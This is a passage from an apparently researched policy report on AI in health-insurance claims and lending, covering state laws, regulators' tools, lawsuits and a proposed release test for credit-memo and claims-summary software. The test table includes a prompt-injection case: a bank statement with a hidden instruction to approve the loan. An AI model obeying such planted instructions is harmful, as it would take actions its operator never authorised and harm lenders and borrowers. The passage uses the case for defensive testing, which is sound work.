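In both California and Washington, a clinician must review the patient's clinical history before refusing care, but neither law specifies whether the clinician must read the original record or can rely on a summary. The teacher could argue that a nurse who never opened her record has not reviewed her history. The insurer could reply that doctors have always relied on colleagues' summaries and that reading 300 pages for every claim was never normal practice.

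Indiana's law is clearer on this point. It bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on medical necessity unless a person first reviews the patient's medical record (HCC Buddy, *New state laws bar AI-only claim downcoding*, 2026). A similar rule for outright denials would have given the nurse a reason to find the emergency doctor's note, but the nurse might still not have had time.

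Laws limited to advance approval, such as Washington's and Utah's, don't cover much of insurers' use of AI. In a 2024 survey of large health insurers cited by Mello and colleagues, 37% said they used AI for advance approval and 44% for deciding claims. In Arizona, by contrast, a health professional must independently review both claims and requests for advance approval before an insurer refuses them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

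Administrative denials are the wider gap. An insurer might refuse the teacher's bill because the hospital sent it late or because her policy excludes the treatment. KFF points out that most of the state laws don't necessarily cover such decisions. A model that misread a date on the bill could therefore cause a refusal with no clinician involved. The limit makes sense because a doctor has no special skill at judging whether a bill arrived on time, but someone still needs to check the date.

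The two kinds of denial can also be hard to tell apart. The insurer might refuse the teacher's claim for "insufficient documentation" because its software found no mention of failed tablets, and treat the refusal as administrative. She could fairly answer that the missing document mattered only because the insurer was judging whether she needed a hospital bed.

Illinois has extended human review to some decisions that aren't medical. Under the state's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*, software may pick out claims for downcoding, but a person must make or review each reduction. That person doesn't have to be a clinician unless the doctor disputes the result. The act clearly covers an emergency doctor's bill, but it is less clear whether it covers the hospital's bill. It excludes self-funded plans under ERISA and doesn't take effect until January 2028.

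### The commissioners' bulletin and evaluation tool

State insurance commissioners have tried to fill some of these gaps through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules that states can adopt. Its 2023 model bulletin covers every type of state-regulated insurance and every stage from pricing to paying claims. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it, according to KFF.

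The bulletin covers decisions "made or supported by" AI, which includes administrative denials and decisions by a nurse who read an AI summary. Under the bulletin, insurers should have written policies on AI and controls against harmful results, and regulators may ask how an insurer tested a system, including one it bought from a vendor. The bulletin mostly explains how existing law applies to AI. For example, many states already forbid insurers to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation, and a regulator could use that rule against an insurer that relied on a faulty summary. The bulletin doesn't set an omission rate above which an insurer must stop using a tool.

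The NAIC has developed an AI evaluation tool to help examiners ask better questions. According to the law firm Fenwick, its four questionnaires cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs the risks, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. An insurer that regards its summary software as clerical help might not classify it as high-risk, and so might leave it out of the third questionnaire.

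Twelve states began testing the NAIC's AI evaluation tool in March 2026. Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026) lists them as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Regulators don't have to use the tool, according to Hilton's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025), but a state can make participation compulsory for the insurers it selects. Industry groups heavily criticised the project. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the commissioners were widening the project's scope.

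According to NAIC (2026), the commissioners planned to revise the tool in September and October and consider adopting it at their November meeting. It is unclear whether they adopted it. Even if they did, each state would decide whether to use it, and insurers' answers would probably stay confidential because states plan to collect them under their examination powers.

Regulation of vendors is less advanced. The commissioners have proposed a registry of companies that supply insurers with data and models, and a working group met in March 2026 to discuss changes to the plan. The law firm Alston & Bird says the registry is not meant to be a licence and would leave insurers responsible for checking their own vendors. The firm also expects the main focus to be on underwriting and pricing, so the registry may have little effect at first on companies that make claims-summary software.

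### The WISeR pilot

The federal government is also testing AI reviews in traditional Medicare, which, unlike Medicare Advantage, has rarely required advance approval. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required it for a list of procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The list includes steroid injections for back pain but not hospital stays like the teacher's. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

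Citing the Government Accountability Office, Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the companies' pay depends partly on requests that do not lead to a paid claim. CMS added two safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The second safeguard will do little if patients in the pilot appeal as seldom as other patients do.

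The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained records that show a difficult start. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns that it questioned. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and one wait of 83 days. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) of the foundation describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. These complaints are serious, but the number of denials doesn't show how many were wrong or whether the software was at fault.

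*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports federal officials' argument that advance approval reduces fraud and contains costs. The first published study suggests that the pilot reduced use of the procedures. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with others over the first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises their results. Steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients who weren't on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

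The study doesn't show that the patients who went without the procedures were the ones who wouldn't have benefited. Levin-Scherz calls the procedures low-value but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. Some treatments may only have been delayed, and some doctors may have stopped requesting approval. The study also doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of advance approval, which tends to reduce the use of a service even when people do all the reviewing.

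### Medical-device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some medical software before companies may sell it. But software generally counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. An insurer's claims summary helps decide who pays, so it would generally fall outside that definition. In 2016 Congress also excluded from the definition software for the administrative work of health facilities, including claims processing, which would cover much of the software hospitals use to prepare bills.

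KFF notes that some people want the FDA to review insurers' coverage algorithms as it reviews AI in medical devices. Insurers would then have to provide evidence that an algorithm is accurate before using it, which none of the state laws described here clearly requires. But the FDA would have to test more than the model, because each insurer adds its own search step and rules.

A 2024 federal regulation already covers claims software more directly. It requires insurers that receive federal money to look for and reduce the risk of discrimination in tools that support decisions about care. The California Department of Insurance says the federal government expressly included utilization review tools. The rule could help if summaries omitted more facts for patients of one race or sex, but not if they omitted facts equally often for everyone.

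### Federal pre-emption of state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration later asked Congress for national standards that would override, or pre-empt, "cumbersome" state AI laws, though it wants states to keep general laws that protect consumers.

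Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies can't easily follow dozens of different rules, and that these differences make the United States less competitive. The claims laws do differ in awkward ways. California regulates any software tool used in a review, while Washington's definition of AI is limited to machine learning and related technologies. After a denial, Washington requires the insurer to describe the reviewer's qualifications to both the patient and the doctor, but Iowa requires this only for the doctor. KFF adds that the public might find a single standard easier to understand. But insurers have long dealt with different rules in every state, so the added burden is probably smaller for them than for a software company new to regulation.

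The main argument against pre-emption is that little may replace the state laws. Self-funded employer plans are a precedent, because ERISA displaced state insurance law for them decades ago and federal regulators have still not explained what a fair review means when AI is involved. A strong national standard would answer this objection, but KFF warns that the current government's preference for deregulation could lead to lax oversight.

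Opponents such as the privacy group EPIC also argue that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the task force can still sue, and the threat of a lawsuit may influence legislators. Colorado replaced its general AI law in May 2026 after Trump's order had named it as onerous, but its governor had wanted changes from the start, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

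Congress has not passed a law pre-empting state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Most state laws on AI in insurance claims govern how insurers use AI, not how companies develop it, so pre-emption limited to development would probably leave them in force.

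Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, however, a federal law generally doesn't override state laws that regulate the business of insurance unless it specifically relates to insurance. A general AI law that didn't mention insurance might therefore leave many state rules on claims in place.

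## How lenders and insurers have tested, disclosed and defended their systems

The rules let lenders and insurers decide how thoroughly to test their systems. Evidence of what they have done comes from their own statements, surveys, and regulators and courts. The companies' own statements tend to be the most favorable, followed by surveys, then evidence from regulators and courts, partly because regulators and plaintiffs look for failures.

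### Knowing which systems are in use

Health insurers' use of AI is better documented than lenders' because sixteen US states used their examination powers to question the larger health insurers in October 2024. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 84% of the 93 companies that answered were applying AI to their health insurance operations. The survey counted generalised linear models as AI. These include logistic regression, which has long been used for loan scores, so a company could be among the 84% without using anything new.

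The 44% for deciding claims and 37% for advance approval that Mello and colleagues cite come from this survey. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gives 62% and 29%, but those figures are calculated differently, from the AI that insurers had already put into production. All four figures are getting old, since the states asked for answers by January 2025. Health insurers were the fourth group in a series of surveys, each of which found more enthusiasm for AI than the one before. Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the survey, acknowledged that the time between the first and latest surveys had surely skewed the numbers, because companies were adopting AI quickly (InsuranceNewsNet, *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*).

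Few insurers said they used AI to refuse care. Of the 76 companies selling individual plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve requests in advance, and only 9 to deny them. The survey's summary says 12% "use" AI for denials, but that is 9 of the 76, so the figure seems to include companies that were only planning or exploring it. The survey question also wouldn't capture the teacher's case, because if software summarises her record and a nurse then refuses the claim, her insurer can truthfully answer that it doesn't use AI for denials. Some companies did list "clinical records review" among their other uses.

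UnitedHealth, which owns the largest US health insurer, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it had about 1,000 uses of AI, some of them in claims. Mello and colleagues seem to overstate the difficulty when they argue that meaningful oversight of so many tools is unrealistic. If each use needed two weeks of review a year, about 40 full-time reviewers could do the work, and UnitedHealth has roughly 400,000 employees. The company can afford to check its tools, but outsiders have no way to tell how well it does so.

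The Bank of England and FCA's November 2024 survey covered financial companies generally. It found that 75% of firms used AI and that foundation models (general-purpose models such as large language models) made up 17% of the uses, according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). There appears to be no equivalent count for US lenders, whose federal examiners began asking for one only this year.

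### Testing before use

Most health insurers say they test. Humphreys gives the answers of 84 companies:

| Question to the insurer | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does it document the accuracy of its models' results? | 69 | 15 |
| Does it test the results for bias? | 63 | 21 |
| Does it audit its models? | 59 | 25 |
| Does it document unfair discrimination? | 53 | 31 |
| Does it use statistics to infer traits such as race? | 32 | 52 |

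Fifteen large insurers had no accuracy records, which is a poor result given how little the question required. An insurer could answer yes whether its tool was right 99% of the time or 70%, and whether it measured accuracy against hospital records or its own past decisions. Measuring against past decisions can be badly misleading, because a tool that copied the insurer's mistakes would score well. Mello and colleagues also warn that training a tool on past denials can entrench them.

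The bias figures are hard to interpret for a different reason. To compare results by race, an insurer needs to know or estimate its members' race. Some use recorded data and fill the gaps by inferring race from names and addresses. But at least 31 of the companies that test results for bias do not infer any protected trait. They may have good records, or they may be testing only for age and sex, which insurers always know, but the survey's yes-or-no answers don't show which.

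Nobody checked the survey answers against the companies' files. The states agreed not to use the answers to judge whether an insurer was obeying the law. That agreement probably made the companies more candid, and if so, the negative answers are the most informative part of the survey.

In the clearest case of missing tests among lenders, the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest, a student lender, had failed to test its automated underwriting models for disparate impact. Earnest settled for $2.5 million in July 2025. One of its models for student loan refinancing considered the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. Two applicants with identical incomes and debts could therefore get different results because they had attended different colleges. The state said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms.

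The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models partly on the discretionary decisions of human underwriters, and that until 2023 an automatic rule refused applicants who lacked at least a green card. Anyone who read the green card rule could have questioned it without statistics. The college variable's effect was harder to detect, because the variable looks like a reasonable predictor of default and may well have been one. Earnest would have had to compare approvals by group, with and without the variable, to see that effect.

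Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. It agreed to stop using the college default rate, test regularly for fair-lending problems and report to the attorney general on its compliance. The case did not involve a language model. A lender that missed a problem in a scoring model with named variables would have more trouble finding one in a memo written by a language model.

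### Lenders that published results

A few lenders have released figures that suggest AI widened access to credit. American Banker reports that approvals at Verity Credit Union, which uses Zest AI's scoring model, rose by 271% for people aged 62 and over, 177% for African Americans, 158% for Hispanic borrowers, 194% for women and 375% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants.

The article names no outside body that measured these increases, and they are hard to interpret. A 271% rise could mean approvals of older applicants went from 20 to 74 or from 2,000 to 7,420. If applications grew just as fast, the approval rate for older applicants did not change. The credit union may well have widened access, but showing that would require approval rates before and after for similar applicants, and later default rates.

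Upstart, an online lending company, went much further. In a 2017 "no-action letter", CFPB staff said they did not intend to act against its model under fair-lending law, and Upstart agreed to share test results. The bureau published some of them in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, with average interest rates 16% lower, and approvals rose for every racial and ethnic group tested. These figures are stronger evidence than Verity's because they compare two models on the same applicants. But Upstart ran the comparison itself, and the result depended on how good the traditional model was.

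In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, found a disparity that those averages did not show. It submitted loan requests to Upstart that differed in the applicant's college. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. A handful of invented applicants can't establish how Upstart treated real ones, and the company disputed the group's method. But it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil-rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model and publish the findings.

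In reports published between 2021 and 2024, Relman Colfax found a substantial gap in approvals for Black applicants but no variable acting as a stand-in for race. It also identified an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap but been somewhat less accurate. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on whether the loss of accuracy was small enough to make the alternative a realistic option. More data alone would not have settled how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller disparity. The reports are probably the most thorough published test of a lender's model.

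Upstart left the CFPB's programme in 2022, when it asked the bureau to end its no-action letter so that it could add many variables to its model without waiting for the bureau to review them. Its reason is understandable, since it is awkward to get advance approval for a model that improves every few months. Other companies with fast-changing systems may avoid committing to outside testing for the same reason.

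### Monitoring after launch

On 19 October 2026 Britain's FCA published the guidance that Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for, in the form of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws the examples from the regulator's supervision, its conversations with industry and its testing programmes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), they cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (keeping important services running when something fails).

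The poor examples mostly concern what happens after launch. Wraight's media alert *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the regulator found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, and sums this up as governance lagging behind deployment. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator had detected failings at more than 200 companies and that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement, though lawyers who advise on enforcement have some commercial interest in predicting it. Latham & Watkins also expects more scrutiny, and advises companies to compare each use of AI with the good and poor examples and to keep evidence of compliance.

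The finding on accountability seems to conflict with the 2024 survey, in which 84% of companies reported having a person accountable for AI, but both can be true. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), which also notes the large proportion, lists four separate jobs that need an owner: approving each use, managing risks from the model and its data, overseeing outside suppliers, and keeping services running. A bank could name one executive for all AI and still have nobody who regularly compares the incomes its software extracts with the original pay stubs. The 2024 survey also found that 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, mostly because they had bought it from someone else.

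Some British banks are testing their systems with help from the regulator, the FCA. It planned two groups of about five to ten companies each for its AI Live Testing scheme (FCA, 2025). Barclays and Lloyds joined the second group in April 2026, and Mortgage Solutions' *FCA to assess good and bad use of AI* (2026) says the regulator will publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Because the companies applied to take part, their systems may be better run than most, so the evaluation may reflect what careful testing can achieve more than it reflects ordinary practice.

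US health insurers describe fairly elaborate monitoring. In the commissioners' survey, 60 of 84 companies documented model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as new cases stop resembling those a model learned from. Companies said they tracked changes in the data, used SHAP to see which inputs drive predictions, repeated bias tests and tried the model on unseen cases. Their accuracy measures included sensitivity (the share of true cases a model finds) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly rules out).

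These methods are sound for a model that produces a score or a yes-or-no answer, but they don't apply easily to a summary, where omissions are hard to count. The insurer could check its inputs for drift every week and never learn that the summaries leave out antibiotics prescribed before admission.

### What patients and borrowers learn

Insurers disclose little about their use of AI. According to Mello and colleagues, fewer than a quarter told doctors and hospitals when they had used it, and only half had a process for deciding when to tell patients. In Humphreys' memo, 36% of insurers said they told consumers what data they collected and used in deciding claims, beyond what credit-reporting law requires, and 42% gave people a chance to correct the data.

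Nearly 92% of the insurers surveyed said they had AI principles modelled on the NAIC's, which include transparency, but only 63% said they had adopted a practice in claims work for giving consumers notice and a way to contest inaccurate data. Some of the others may consider the ordinary appeals process sufficient, but a patient who doesn't know that software summarised the record is unlikely to ask what the summary left out.

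Lenders disclose more about their decisions, mainly because US law requires them to give reasons for a refusal, but not much more about their technology. TD, for example, describes what its mortgage agent does but declined to name the model behind it. The legal requirement doesn't guarantee that the reasons are accurate, and Massachusetts also alleged that Earnest had sent some applicants inaccurate ones.

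### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over AI in insurance concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It is a predictive model, not a language model, and it compares the patient with past patients who had similar diagnoses, ages and living arrangements. The tool belonged to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

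In November 2023 the families of two men who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, his insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors described his muscles as paralysed and weak. His family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year, according to the complaint. Dale Tetzloff had a stroke at 74. His doctor recommended at least 100 days of care, but the insurer tried to stop paying after 20. He won an appeal, but the insurer cut off payment again at 40 days. Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states.

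The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the prediction override the judgement of patients' own doctors and knew that the tool had a 90% error rate. This widely quoted figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to the complaint. Like the 82% for Medicare Advantage as a whole, it leaves out denials that nobody appealed, so it isn't an error rate in the usual sense. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

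The allegation about staff matters more for judging human sign-off. The news site STAT reported that managers told naviHealth employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average across many patients, it would leave more room but still push that average towards the prediction. The complaint says employees who strayed from the prediction risked losing their jobs.

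UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit. It says nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations" but serves as a guide to what care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This could be literally accurate even if most of the allegations are true, because the tool can set the date on which staff expect to issue a denial without issuing the denial itself.

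A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. American Banker attributes a ninefold rise in one category of denials between 2019 and 2022 to the company's use of AI. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the company could have tightened its policies in other ways over the same years, and the rates alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

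In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed part of the case to go ahead. UnitedHealth had argued that the families should first have exhausted Medicare's appeals process, but the judge excused them from doing so. He dismissed most of their state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A court can compare that promise with what the company did without ruling on what Medicare covers.

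The families' best claim therefore depends on a sentence in a brochure. If UnitedHealth had written that it used predictive software to help decide when care should end, the claim would be weaker, even if no patient's treatment had changed. An insurer could respond by having a doctor actually make each decision, or by rewording its documents.

Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the case had forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information by 29 September 2026. That information could show how often staff departed from the tool's predictions and what happened to staff who did, which would be better evidence than the 90% figure. No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true. Patients have brought a similar suit against Humana, which used the same tool.

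### Bulk denials at UMR

The Department of Labor's case against bulk denials also involved a UnitedHealth company, UMR, which processes claims for more than 2,000 self-funded employer plans. The department sued UMR in July 2023 for refusing emergency-room claims based on diagnosis codes alone. The law required UMR to consider whether a sensible person with the patient's symptoms would have thought they were having an emergency. A patient whose chest pain turned out to be acid reflux would meet that standard, but the diagnosis code would show only reflux. The department also alleged that for a time UMR had refused every claim for urine drug screening as medically unnecessary, without looking at any patient's circumstances.

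UMR later settled for about $20 million. The case may not have involved AI, since a fixed list of codes can produce denials like these, as it did in Cigna's PxDx system. The UMR case is still the more useful precedent for patients in employer plans, because the department had to prove only that nobody had applied the right test to each claim, not how the software worked. A denial based on a language model's summary would be harder to attack this way, since the insurer could point to a document that discusses the individual patient.

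### Why companies behave this way

UnitedHealth called nH Predict a guide, and Cigna denied that PxDx was an algorithm. A summary tool classed as "decision support" or administrative help may fall outside some state laws on claims. The label may also affect how the company tests the tool, because many companies base testing on a tool's risk category. If managers classify summary software as clerical, nobody may be assigned to check the summaries for missing facts.

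Insurers and lenders have different financial incentives, but the difference is less clear-cut than Kareem Saleh of FairPlay, who sells to lenders, suggested to American Banker. He said that insurers have strong incentives to minimise payouts, while a bank earns its profit by making loans. Medicare, for example, pays a private plan a set amount per member, so each day in a nursing home that the plan refuses to cover saves it money. But UMR was mostly spending employers' money, not its own, and the allegations against it look much like those against insurers that keep what they save. A bank also loses too little on one wrongly refused borrower to have much reason to look for the mistake.

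Vendor secrecy explains gaps in disclosure to regulators less well than critics often suggest. Humphreys reports that 85% of the insurers said their contracts with suppliers did not limit what they could disclose to regulators. But insurers built only 10% of their models entirely in-house, and an insurer that is free to disclose everything it has may still have no test results from its supplier. Patients and researchers have no right comparable to the regulators' to request this information.

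The lender or insurer usually remains liable when a system it bought goes wrong, which should encourage it to test. But liability also gives its lawyers a reason for caution, because if a lender measures a racial gap and keeps using the model, the measurement may later become evidence against it. Upstart's openness gave its critics a detailed public account of a disparity that other lenders may share without knowing. Not testing is also a risk, since the allegations against Earnest included a failure to test. Federal agencies no longer enforce disparate impact in most lending, so that risk now comes mainly from states and private lawsuits, and a lender's reason to look for a disparity depends increasingly on where its borrowers live.

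## What a behavioural test for these applications would measure

Nobody appears to have published a complete release test for AI that writes credit memos or summarises hospital claims, but researchers, regulators and testing companies have proposed or tried most of the parts. The main gap is the pass mark, which no regulator has set, so any figure a lender or insurer chooses is partly a judgement about how many errors are tolerable.

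### Tests of working applications

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing companies. According to the *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from the AI Verify Foundation, the non-profit that ran the pilot, an outside company had to test each application as a whole, not just its model. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The organisers did not ask for the results, so the pilot produced more information about how to test such applications than about how often they fail.

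One of the 17 applications is fairly close to a claims summariser. Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and to recommend follow-up. The testing company SoftServe compared the output with answers specialists had prepared for about 100 past reports (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). It used ordinary code to check eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and then the recommendation separately.

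The recommendation was sometimes right even when a fact was wrong, probably because other facts led to the same advice. SoftServe would have missed those errors if it had graded only the recommendations. It also concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real documents.

The pilot also included an application that the bank Standard Chartered uses to draft emails to wealth-management clients. PwC measured how often the drafts contained invented or contradictory statements. It used a language model as the judge, which let it test many samples, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025).

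PwC's *Testing the untestable* reports one of the few published outcomes of such testing. Its testers found that hallucinations in a generative tool at Virgin Money exceeded the bank's risk tolerance, and the bank added controls. They also found that high accuracy depended on well-trained staff. PwC is describing its own work, but the account shows that a test led to changes in an application.

Britain's AI Live Testing scheme helps companies examine systems that are ready for real customers. According to the FCA, the first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Gain Credit. Its projects covered debt resolution, financial advice and complaints. The second group includes Experian and UBS, and the FCA (2026) says its uses include credit-score insights for consumers and payments made by AI agents. Neither announcement mentions credit memos. The second group is testing until the end of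 2026, so the scheme can't yet show how well these systems perform.

Singapore has continued its work with a permanent testing sandbox, which the OECD says launched in July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) announces an accreditation programme for testers. According to the foundation's *What's next?*, Singapore's voluntary testing guidelines initially covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. That list does not name material omissions, the kind of failure that led the teacher's insurer to refuse payment.

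### The credit-memo writer

A test should start from the job the AI is used for. Choong, Greene and colleagues (*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, 2026) asked 17 US finance experts to describe uses of AI in terms of the users, the people affected, the intended outcomes, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures of success. They used a language model, with human checks, to turn six of these uses into 107 test scenarios. Sixteen of the scenarios concern credit memos, including memos for small-business loans like the bakery's.

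The bakery's bank might allow the application to read the loan file, draft a memo, give the source page for each figure and list any missing documents. The application must not contact the owner, alter the file or send a decision. Each row of the table describes a test of one behaviour.

| Behaviour | Test case | Failure | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A file with checked figures | The memo gives sales as profit | AI Verify Foundation |
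| No material omissions | One café chain buys 40% of the bread | The memo leaves this out | AI Verify Foundation |
| Stability | The same file twice, then with the documents reordered or the owner's letter reworded | The memo's figures or main risks change | AI Verify Foundation; Vohra and Ravikiran on order |
| Equal treatment | Two files that differ only in the owner's name | Memos for one group consistently stress more risks | Counterfactual audits |
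| Admitting missing evidence | A file without last year's tax return | The memo estimates the income without saying so | AI Verify Foundation |
| Authorised actions | A bank statement with a hidden instruction to approve the loan | The application obeys it | OpenAI's model tests; OCC on permitted actions |

Testers need to define faithfulness before they measure it. The AI Verify Foundation warns that some metrics measure whether the source supports a statement, while others measure only whether the source doesn't contradict it. A memo's prediction that the bakery's sales will keep rising might pass the second test, but it would fail the first because nothing in the file supports it. A lender should use the stricter definition, which requires support from the source.

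To measure stability for Standard Chartered, PwC calculated how similar the drafts were when the inputs were identical. But two memos can have almost the same wording and still contain different income figures, so the bank should also compare their figures and conclusions.

Credit staff who did not build the application should list the important facts in each file before they see the memo. They also need enough authority to stop the release, as in the "effective challenge" that the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes. Code can check the figures, and a language model can grade the prose if people check a sample of its grades. PwC warns that a grading model from the same family as the application's model might be biased, although PwC had not seen this in its own work.

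An illustrative pass mark would be no material errors in 300 randomly chosen files, no unauthorised actions, and no group difference that remains after statistical correction. The bank should also have staff write memos on some of the same files. If their memos contain more material errors than the application's, refusing to release the application could leave borrowers worse off.

### The claims summariser

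The summariser's task is to find the facts relevant to the insurer's criteria, cite the page for each one and state which facts it could not find. It may not recommend a refusal or change a billing code. Mello and colleagues want insurers to apply the highest scrutiny to tools that could falsely signal that a request isn't approvable. A fabricated fever might cause the insurer to pay for an unnecessary stay, while omitting the teacher's tablets could leave her with the bill. The insurer should therefore count errors for and against payment separately.

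The test cases could come from closed claims. Clinicians would read each full record and mark the facts that matter under the coverage rules. In the teacher's case, those facts include any signs of sepsis and how long she had taken tablets. Clinicians would probably agree more about this than about which facts are medically important, a question on which the clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study disagreed.

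Harder cases should include a record that mentions the tablets only once, in the emergency doctor's note, and another with two conflicting dates for the first dose. A third record should have no information on whether the patient took tablets. The summary should then say that the record does not mention them, rather than "no previous treatment". The insurer should also repeat the memo writer's tests of order, wording, names and hidden instructions.

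If a summary leaves out the tablets, testers should find out whether the search step failed to find them or the model left them out. SoftServe's separate checks on facts and recommendations follow the same principle. SoftServe also checks the output for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) when the application has reported no adenomas.

Two clinicians should grade each summary independently, with a third to settle disagreements, much as Williams and colleagues did. They should not average the facts into one score, because a summary with nine of ten facts would score 90% even if the missing fact decided the claim. The AI Verify Foundation gives the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report as an example of a possible "deal-breaker".

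The insurer could pass a tool only if its summaries of 300 random claims omit nothing that would change the decision. Current tools might fail this test, since doctors at Stanford reported omissions in 25 of 100 summaries, though it is unclear how many would have changed a payment decision.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the summariser passes, with no material omissions in 300 claims. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

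(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If a test of n cases finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 cases, that bound is 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would find no failures.

At 100,000 claims a year, a 1% rate means 1,000 summaries with a material omission. At the illustrative rates used earlier for reviewers and denials, these omissions would lead to 120 wrong denials a year before any appeals. The real number could be much lower, since 1% is an upper limit and not an estimate. The insurer would need 3,000 clean cases to bring the limit down to 0.1%, or 100 summaries a year.

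A test that allows no failures will reject many good applications. An application that omits a decisive fact in 1 claim out of 200 is well within the 1% limit but would fail such a test with 300 cases 78% of the time. Allowing one failure in about 475 cases tests for the same limit and raises that application's chance of passing from 22% to 31%. A larger sample that allows several failures would raise it further.

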